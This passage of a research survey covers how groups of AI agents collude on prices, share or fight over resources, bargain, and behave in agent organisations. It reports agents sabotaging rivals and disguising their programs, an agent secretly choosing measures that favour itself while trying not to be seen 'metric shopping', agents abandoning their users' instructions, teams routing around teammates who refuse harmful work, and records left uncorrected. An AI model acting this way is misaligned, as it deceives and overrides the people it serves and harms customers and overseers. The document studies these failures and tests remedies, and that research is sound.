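Cost differences can even help agents collude, by giving them a way to divide the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) had two firms choose how much to produce of two goods (Cournot competition). Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up selling only the good it made more cheaply, without communicating with the other. Buyers' gains from trade fell to about 73% of what they would have been under ordinary competition. The agents still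 divided the market when the costs were almost equal, at 49 and 50.

Theory also predicts that collusion will collapse if everyone knows when the market will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the final week, so both sellers will cheat. That means they have nothing to lose by cheating the week before, and so on back to the start. Experiments usually hide the end date, which is realistic, since most shops don't know when they will close. Making agents less patient may be harder than the theory suggests. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, the average price stayed at 1.69.

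The strongest reason to doubt this is that high prices should attract new sellers. If both kettle shops charge $40, someone else can open a shop, charge $30 and take their customers. Calvano and his colleagues let a firm enter and leave at random, but real firms are most likely to enter when profits are high, and none of these experiments modelled that. A new firm would probably break up collusion faster in online retail than in petrol, where it would need land and a station. But the new firm might use the same kind of agent as its rivals and settle at their price.

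### Which remedies work?

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little. *Institutional AI* (2026), as described in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested pairs of language models in a Cournot market, with 90 runs for each set of rules. An instruction not to collude did not reduce collusion, but a system that enforced rules from outside the agents did. Similarly, El and Zou found that models became more deceptive even when told to stay truthful. Enforcement would be harder in a real market, because a regulator often doesn't know the sellers' costs and so can't easily tell a high price from a fair one.

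Regulators could also test pricing software before shops use it. Clark and Ershov suggest running it in simulated markets and flagging programs that punish price cuts. This test would probably catch the Q-learning programs, but it might miss Claude and Gemini, which rarely retaliated in Lee's markets once prices had settled. It could also flag an honest shop that promises to match any competitor's price. Measuring the resulting prices would avoid both problems, as long as the test included the models the software would face.

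Customers could use their own AI agents to find the cheapest seller, but *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

### What competition law covers

American and European law both focus on how sellers come to charge a high price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination between firms. If Maria and David agree on a price of $40 and have their agents charge it, they break the law in either place. If their agents reach $40 just by watching each other's prices, they probably don't. Clark and Ershov reached that conclusion for most jurisdictions in 2023, and Lee wrote in October 2026 that antitrust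 law still generally requires an agreement.

The law is less clear if the agents agree on a price by email without their owners' knowledge. Officials have indicated that ignorance won't be much of a defence. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it would be for an employee.

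Sellers can also coordinate through software they all get from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov describe more than 20 American lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and another over software used by Las Vegas hotels. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of landlords' private data. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the hotel case in August 2025. Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

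Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order remedies after an investigation finds that competition in a market is seriously impaired, without proving that firms made an agreement or broke the law. This may suit silent collusion better than trying to identify a guilty firm. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with either, so a court that punished the seller who led the increase would often miss the one who gained most.

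## Do agents acting for different people share resources or fight over them?

When two shop agents keep kettle prices high, their owners gain and customers pay more. Agents acting for different people can also fail in ways that hurt the people they work for. Suppose Maria and David run separate shops but share a delivery van, and each tells an agent to get the week's parcels out. Both agents might book the van for Monday and leave it parked on Tuesday, or they might keep cancelling each other's bookings. A single agent working for both shops could avoid these problems by drawing up a timetable.

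### One agent each, or one for everyone?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much people lose this way. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, groups of people had to share a resource that could not satisfy everyone. The experiment compared a coordinator, one agent serving the whole group, with a team in which each person had their own agent. In the main version, the team's agents could message each other.

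In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In a typical scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is only 100 million. The score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. In another setting, four programmers each want to add a fix to a shared program before a deadline, but there isn't time to test all four.

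The third setting is a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients need appointments before a deadline, so somebody has to reschedule a routine patient. A case succeeds only if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the routine patient gets a new one. The table gives results for two Claude models.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
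| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Program repairs | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Program repairs | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group food order or a trip booking, and one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

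Without messages, teams sharing the token budget achieved only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But messages didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could also pass on facts through shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and about 70% with them.

### Why the separate agents did worse

Open fighting explains little of the gap. In the token-budget setting, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. An agent that never starts its researcher's jobs has failed at its most basic duty to that researcher, even though it has taken nothing from anyone.

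GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Although the researchers whose jobs were affected would probably consider this unfair, runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because some jobs had to be cut and no one volunteered theirs.

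In the food and travel setting, agents often placed the order before they had read the request. The agent placing the order had been sent the request at least 94% of the time, but could see it only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Agents that could see the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, and those that couldn't did so 19% to 36% of the time. Late messages were therefore a large part of the problem, though agents also overrode requests they had seen.

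More than half of the Claude teams in this setting also had an agent that made an unsupported claim about a person. A Claude model judged which claims were unsupported, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human judgments.

When the programmers' agents learned the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams completed repairs worth about 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator managed. Sonnet 5 teams did about as well if they were also told to drop the least important repair. The agents still worked for four different people in these tests, which suggests that their earlier problem was the lack of an agreed order, though each scenario had only five runs.

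The clinic agents seem to have been too reluctant to inconvenience anyone. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Some patients revealed the relevant facts over several calls, but in 80% of the cases like this that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate from 71% to 95%. A coordinator with the same instructions might improve too.

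Putting one agent in charge helped only in some settings. In the token-budget setting, adding an agent to direct the others improved the results of Claude teams of every size. In the food and travel setting, 47% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when only a lead agent could place the order, but 46% succeeded when they were simply run again. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages made 73% succeed.

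Separate agents have different principals, and each starts with only part of the information, so comparing them with a coordinator does not isolate the effect of rivalry. To do that, researchers would need a team with the same split of information in which every agent works for the whole group. The priority list and the clinic instructions succeeded without making the agents work for the same person, which suggests that much of the gap in those two settings was miscoordination.

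### Using too much and using too little

Sharing becomes harder when taking more today leaves less for tomorrow. Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100. Each boat can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If one boat takes 15, it gains 5 tonnes immediately, but the lake recovers only to 90 and all five boats share the loss. If all five take 15, the lake recovers only to 50, which is less than the 75 they would need to repeat the catch the next month.

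In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models faced choices like these, and most of the models used up the resource. Those models are now old. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, such studies also measure scores in a game rather than outcomes a user would notice, such as a lost appointment or an unfinished job.

Newer agents can overuse a shared resource very quickly. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

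Agents requesting the same resource face a social dilemma. An agent that asks 30 times a second may get ahead of agents that ask once. But if all of them do it, none has a better chance than before, and the system has to handle far more requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, which would depend on the agents being willing to follow them. The operator could instead limit every agent to one request a minute, which would treat them all equally and wouldn't require any of them to be considerate.

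The flood was so large partly because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate pieces of work the same name.

Agents that make similar choices can also leave capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on where each agent sent its request. Some groups received nothing extra, some received one number that all nine agents saw, and some received a different number for each agent.

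| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol (OpenAI) | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Across all 24 groups, Sol agents sent about 74% of their requests to option A when the numbers matched within a group and 73% when they differed. But no Sol group completed all eight jobs with matching numbers, while nine did with different numbers. Different numbers seem to have helped by making agents in the same group choose different options.

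Suppose nine delivery vans share two loading bays, with room for six vans at the north bay and three at the south. If every van's agent follows the same reasoning, all nine go north and three have to wait. If each agent instead picks north with a probability of two thirds, the vans split six and three about 27% of the time, and most other splits are close. Some randomness can therefore serve the owners better than identical reasoning. It doesn't help every model, though, as Anthropic's Haiku chose option A whatever number it was shown.

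### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can take turns using a van to deliver parcels, but they can't all succeed when their instructions conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the program running there in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, watching the agents for four hours each time.

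Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out of their accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' software and disguised their own programs as somebody else's.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way to stop; and runs that never settled. About 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours.

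The improvement from older to newer models is encouraging, but in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended peacefully, one agent had first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

A truce among agents can also be bad for the people they work for. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the clash and asked a person to step in. All three users would probably have wanted this, since only they could say how much each language mattered. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled it themselves by holding a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions.

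Even the contest wasn't entirely fair. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Nobody had asked the three users whether they accepted a contest or its measures. The 98% figure is the share of runs in which the agents made peace, including runs where two of the three users didn't get what they asked for.

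Still, a contest is better than an endless fight. Suppose each of three users values a working program at 10 if it is in their own language and 4 if it is in another, and values a broken server at 0. An unsettled fight gives everybody 0, while a contest that each agent is equally likely to win gives each user 6 on average. Asking the users could be better still, because a short conversation would reveal whether one of them strongly needs a particular language while the other two barely care, which a test of speed doesn't measure.

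The instructions made conflict unavoidable, so the results don't measure how often agents in real offices will clash. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in actual use. The agents also began without knowing they had colleagues, which may have affected how they behaved. In the token-budget setting, where agents could look one another up and send messages, Opus 5 never cancelled anyone else's job without consent. But the tasks and models differ too much between the two settings to attribute this to messaging alone.

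### How well does an agent know the person it bargains for?

People with competing claims often settle them by bargaining, and an agent can do this badly without any malice towards either side. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees told Claude agents what they wanted to buy and sell, then left the agents to trade. One participant asked for an agent that negotiated like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. About 70 people took part in December 2025, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*

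Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled version. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their tastes.

On average, an agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short chat, but an agent could still bargain skilfully and come back with a book its person didn't want. Across the market as a whole, the agents traded well, and the results fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

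Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. If that holds in other markets, a person with a weaker model can't make up the difference by telling it to bargain hard.

凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better than others. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners liked less so that everyone could get one. Most people would probably approve of that at an office book swap, but few would want their agent to accept a lower salary so that a stranger could have a higher one. Unless the agent asks, it has to guess whether its owner would want it to make such a sacrifice.

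Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while reaching a fair result. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other side. Some suspicion seems necessary. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and in one, an agent used hidden instructions to try to make its opponent reveal confidential information.

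In other research, the person behind the agent matters more than Project Swap might suggest. *Agentic Interactions* finds that people differ widely in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want. People's gender and personality helped to predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about either. The two findings could both be right, because changing an agent's bargaining style may matter less than changing its model, but a person who leaves out the most important fact can still get a bad deal with the best model.

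### How much should the other side know?

Maria's agent serves her better if it has her maximum price for a pallet of kettles. If the wholesaler's agent also has that figure, it can demand exactly that amount. But if the two sides have no information about each other, they may miss a deal that would suit both.

Erdogan and colleagues tested this trade-off with ten language models. In their main trading game, two agents owned different goods and could exchange them. All agents knew how much they valued each good. Some also knew which goods the other side preferred, and some knew exactly how much the other side valued each one.

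Suppose Maria has spare kettles and David has spare toasters. Maria values a kettle at $10 and a toaster at $30, while David values a kettle at $30 and a toaster at $10. If they swap two kettles for two toasters, each gains $40. Now suppose Maria's agent learns David's exact values. It can offer one kettle for two toasters, which gains Maria $50. David's agent may accept because David still gains $10, but the total gain has fallen from $80 to $60.

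In one selected example, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents made exchanges with the same proportions. They reached half of the maximum gain when they knew only their own values, all of it when they knew each other's preferences, and 75% when they knew the exact values. Over all 90 markets, however, knowing the exact values helped Sonnet 5. The table shows the average share of the possible gains that agents achieved. The auction rows come from a separate game with three buyers and three sellers.

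| Game | Model | Knew only rankings | Knew exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the trade rows, exact values improved the results of models that had been missing good trades and worsened the results of those that already found nearly all the gains. Exact values helped more when trading was more complicated. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, they improved the results of nine of the ten models and hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's.

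Auctions were different because the agents had only one chance to name a price. Suppose a kettle costs the seller $20 and is worth $40 to the buyer. If the seller's agent knows the buyer's value, it may ask for $35. If the buyer's agent knows the seller's cost, it may offer $25. No sale takes place, and together the two people lose the $20 a sale would have given them. When agents knew the other side's exact value or cost, sellers running on all ten models set higher markups over their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten bid further below what the goods were worth to them.

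When two agents bargained over a single item, knowing the exact values often led to more deals but less even splits. With Grok 4.7 and up to six messages, exact values raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but sellers took 99% of the gains when they made the opening offer and 17% when the buyer did. Longer conversations made the split fairer for several other models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. At six messages, exact values improved the overall result for seven of the ten models.

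Agents also tried to pass off greedy offers as fair. A GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal. In such cases, knowing the other side's values can protect the person an agent represents. Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept deals that were worse for its side than not trading, but never when it had exact values.

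A mediator might preserve the benefits of full information while making agents less able to press each other for concessions. When a mediator that knew both sides' values proposed exchanges for the two agents to accept or reject, the results were close to the maximum. Direct negotiation in the same markets went better when the agents knew less. Maria could therefore tell the mediator everything and David's agent very little, provided she trusted whoever ran the mediator.

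### When is your own agent bad for you?

Some people can gain even when the total is lower. Suppose a coordinator achieves a fraction *C* of the best possible total and separate agents achieve a smaller fraction *T*. A person does better with their own agent only if their share of the total grows by a factor of more than *C*/*T*.

Opus 5's average results in the token-budget setting give a *C*/*T* of 64/30, or about 2.1. If four researchers would otherwise share equally, each would need more than 53% of the finished value to come out ahead, so at most one could. For the programmers, *C*/*T* is 92/81, or about 1.14. Each would need just over 28%, so up to three of the four could gain at the expense of the last. More people could therefore have a selfish reason to prefer their own agents when the loss from poor coordination is smaller.

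People also have to choose without knowing who will end up ahead. With GPT-6 Sol, in the trading markets that gave one side more scope to press the other for better terms, exact values raised the favoured side's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the other side's by 22.5. Someone equally likely to be on either side would lose 5.7 points on average. Maria might be pleased with her agent after one hard bargain but still be worse off after a year if everyone's agents bargained the same way.

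Choosing a shared coordinator might not protect a person from the losses that separate agents cause. If everyone else in a group uses the coordinator, a person who brings a separate agent may get more than their share. For example, the first diners with AI assistants could reserve every table in town. Others would then have reason to follow, until everyone had a separate agent and the group got less in total. Paliskara and colleagues compared groups in which everyone or nobody had a separate agent, so their results can't show whether the first person to leave the coordinator would gain.

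A coordinator also has to decide whose work to drop, and it may favour whoever pays for it. The programmers' agents did well once they had information about which repairs mattered most, which suggests a way to keep separate agents and avoid some of the losses. People who share a van, a budget or a clinic could agree on an order of priority in advance and let each agent argue for its own principal within it.

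## Do organisations made of AI agents behave worse than a single agent?

Agents that work for different people can waste a shared budget or double-book a van. Maria could avoid such clashes by using a team of agents that all work for her shop, with one to buy stock, one to write advertisements and one to answer complaints. Such a team is an AI organisation, a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards one goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations running on some models behaved much worse than a single agent, although one might expect a team of agents that each behave well alone to do at least as well together, because they can catch one another's mistakes.

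### Twelve jobs in which bad behaviour pays

Shen and colleagues gave the same jobs to single agents and to organisations running on the same model. Ten were requests for business advice, each based on a case, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which American authorities had penalised a company. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

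The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. They scored the software by running it on new data. Seven language models scored the business proposals from 1 to 7 for usefulness to the client and for ethics. The ethics score was based on the constitution Anthropic publishes to describe how Claude should behave.

With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal earns nearly full marks for ethics. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points.

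Language models might give a harmful proposal a high ethics score because it sounds careful. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company followed them. The raters didn't know who wrote each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and organisations' proposals 0.38, while the language models gave 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was slightly smaller with human raters. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much the raters would have disagreed.

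In one job, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending and noted that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue. A single agent refused to target them and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000, encouraging borrowers to refinance every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

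### The sepsis task

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reused the two software tasks. In its version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are asked to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The program is tested on the records of 100 simulated patients, 28 of whom have sepsis.

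| What the program does | Sepsis cases missed | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone | 0 | $4,000 |
| Treats 27 patients with sepsis and nobody else | 1 | $1,445 |
| Treats 14 patients with sepsis and nobody else | 14 | $990 |

Even a program that diagnosed every patient correctly could not meet both targets. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, but the budget covers only 14. The agents therefore have to decide how many deaths to accept in order to save money.

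In the original experiment, organisations running on Opus 4.1 scored 0.15 lower than single agents for avoiding missed cases and 0.16 higher for saving money, on scales from 0 to 1. But a high score for avoiding missed cases doesn't necessarily show good judgement. With Opus 4.5, most single agents wrote programs that prompted a language model about each patient without giving it any examples, and these programs tended to recommend treating everyone, which a hospital could do without any software.

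### How harm gets past a team

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that dividing the work often hid the harm. Agents that handled only web searches or financial projections did their part without considering who might get hurt, whereas single agents had to consider the whole job.

In one run of the news task, one agent on a team wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation. But a different agent wrote the ranking code, which moved articles up the list if they were more likely to be false. As a result, 88% of the team's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The mistake brought in more views but left the client with a false description of the program.

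Refusing was also less effective in a team. When some agents refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If each agent has a 50% chance of refusing a harmful job, an agent working alone would stop the job half the time. If a team of eight can work around anyone who refuses, the job stops only when all eight refuse, which would happen about 0.4% of the time if they decided independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so the real figure would probably be higher, but no more than 50%.

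Other agents objected without refusing. They added warnings or legal precautions to a harmful plan, and the plan went ahead.

Teams can also make bad decisions that benefit nobody. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make choices such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, though those running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. Single agents given all the facts almost always chose correctly.

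Agents that share the facts can still behave badly, however. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, five agents ran a simulated service company after an outage at a medical customer. Each described the cause in a way that suited its own role, and later agents built on those accounts. All five eventually saw decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the company's records, which wrongly showed that the customer was not due a review and possible credit. A single agent kept accurate records in the same situation. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the author tried several scenarios in which the team behaved well before finding this one.

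### Does a better model solve the problem?

Upgrading from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and organisations in two of the three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for business advice and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because both improved by the same amount.

The two OpenAI models showed no general gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in an organisation, so an agent can behave badly without being part of one. Organisations running on GPT-5-mini had trouble sending correctly formatted emails.

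Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, most of them newer, in teams of one manager and eight programmers. In the sepsis task, teams of the most capable model, Mythos Preview, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than its single agents did. This was the largest gap of any model, but in the news task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An owner therefore can't assume that a model's teams will do well at one job because they did well at another.

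Owners also have little published information to rely on. Anderson notes that the safety reports companies release with new models contain almost no tests of groups of agents. He warns that a group can resist correction even if each member would accept it.

### How much does diffusion of responsibility explain?

In a 1968 psychology experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others were present. This is called diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues investigated whether AI agents in teams similarly fail to prevent a harm that they would have prevented alone.

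The researchers had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then compared runs that were alike in these respects to see how much of the gap remained.

Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The gap narrowed to 18.4 points among runs that matched on whether anyone tested the program, to 16.8 points among runs that also matched on whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 3.9 points among runs that also matched on whether anyone tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility therefore accounted for about 84% of the gap.

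In the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance. An agent noticed the harm in about 7% of team runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task.

The 84% figure is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers observed whether agents tested and fixed their programs but didn't control this, so something else might have caused both the fixes and the better results. The language model that labelled the runs was also given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

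Other research suggests that the problem is not limited to Claude. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in Claude, Gemini and GPT models, in tests where a model could either work out an answer or go along with others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had copies of six models from other companies discuss moral dilemmas in groups of two or three. All six became more willing to harm one person directly for the sake of others. These groups did not divide up any work, so discussion alone can change what agents accept. But the result may not apply to cases like overcharging borrowers to please a bank, which is very different from sacrificing one person to save five.

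### Why a safety lead helped more than a group chat

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make teams behave more like single agents. The table shows how each changed the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team. The first column shows how much better a single agent did.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
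|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

A group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but didn't narrow it for Opus 4.6. Agents could raise problems in the chat, but none was assigned to look for them.

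Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Shen and colleagues had already found that reviewers in their teams often ran the existing tests and approved a teammate's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. The safety lead was different because that one programmer had to check the finished program and was allowed to change anyone's code. Teams with a lead tested their programs more and fixed more of the problems they found.

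The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped even though it barely changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each programmer more cautious about their own part.

Neither measure worked reliably alone, but with both, teams scored close to or above single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents beat ordinary teams by 12.4 points on average, and using both measures narrowed that gap by 8.5 points. A similar combination also worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing business proposals.

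### Would a market reward the less ethical organisation?

The agents in these experiments cooperated within their teams and had no outside rivals, so the results don't show that competition makes organisations behave badly. The link to competition is an inference: if organisations earn more because they are less ethical, owners who want to keep up with rivals may choose them, and they will spread through selection.

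Organisations don't always do better at business, though. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents that had the same computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better at financial analysis, which is easy to divide, but as much as 70% worse at planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.5 organisations had almost no ethics gap on the business proposals, but they had also lost most of their business advantage. Competition would most strongly favour organisations over single agents where the job is easy to divide and the harm is profitable.

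A plan with a high business score can still lose money if the company is caught and penalised. Suppose the harmful loan plan would earn the bank $30 million more than the ethical one, but the bank would have to pay $335 million if caught, the amount Countrywide Financial paid to settle claims of lending discrimination. The harmful plan would then make more money on average only if the chance of getting caught were below about 9%. All ten business jobs came from cases that regulators pursued, so they can't show how often such plans go unpunished.

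*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that rewarded better behaviour. Agents earned points by posting memes on a simulated social media site, which sometimes removed harmful ones. In tournaments between agents, the more ethical agents finished higher overall. But when single agents had to hit a target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. Pressure to survive can therefore make agents behave worse even in a market that rewards good behaviour. The study didn't test teams of agents, so it doesn't show whether a market would favour them.

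### How to test the link to competition

Researchers could test the inference by having single agents and organisations run the same simulated shop, with and without a rival. All four versions should use the same model and computing budget, and the same controls for instructions and income as the kettle-shop test.

Suppose that, without a rival, a single agent makes false promises to 10% of customers and an organisation of agents does so to 15%. If these figures rise to 20% and 25% with a rival, competition worsens the behaviour of both by the same amount. If they rise to 20% and 40%, competition worsens the organisation's behaviour more.

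A second experiment could test whether competition favours less ethical organisations. Researchers would start with 100 shops, some run by single agents, some by ordinary organisations and some by organisations with a safety lead and a safety document. After each simulated quarter, the owners of the ten least profitable shops would copy the ten most profitable. In a control group, they would copy ten shops at random. If ordinary organisations spread only when owners copy the most profitable shops, and customers receive more false promises as these organisations spread, the market is rewarding the less ethical form. If organisations with a safety lead and document spread just as fast, owners could protect customers without becoming less competitive. Repeating the experiment with different chances of getting caught would show how much enforcement it takes to change the result.

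## Do AI agents and people cooperate less with each other than with their own kind?

If Maria's agent drops her wholesaler for one that charges less, the wholesaler has lost to a better offer. The wholesaler would have a stronger complaint if another supplier only matched its offer and the agent chose that supplier because an AI ran it. People may also treat agents worse than they treat each other. A customer who would never lie to Maria might make a false refund claim to her agent. Both habits can exist without competition, but competition could make them more harmful.

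### Do models favour text written by models?

For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected descriptions that people had written of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models, none newer than 2024, wrote their own descriptions of the same items. The same models then read one description by a person and one by a model, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Thirteen people made similar choices without knowing who had written each description.

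The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model's description.

| Items | Model that wrote the description | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

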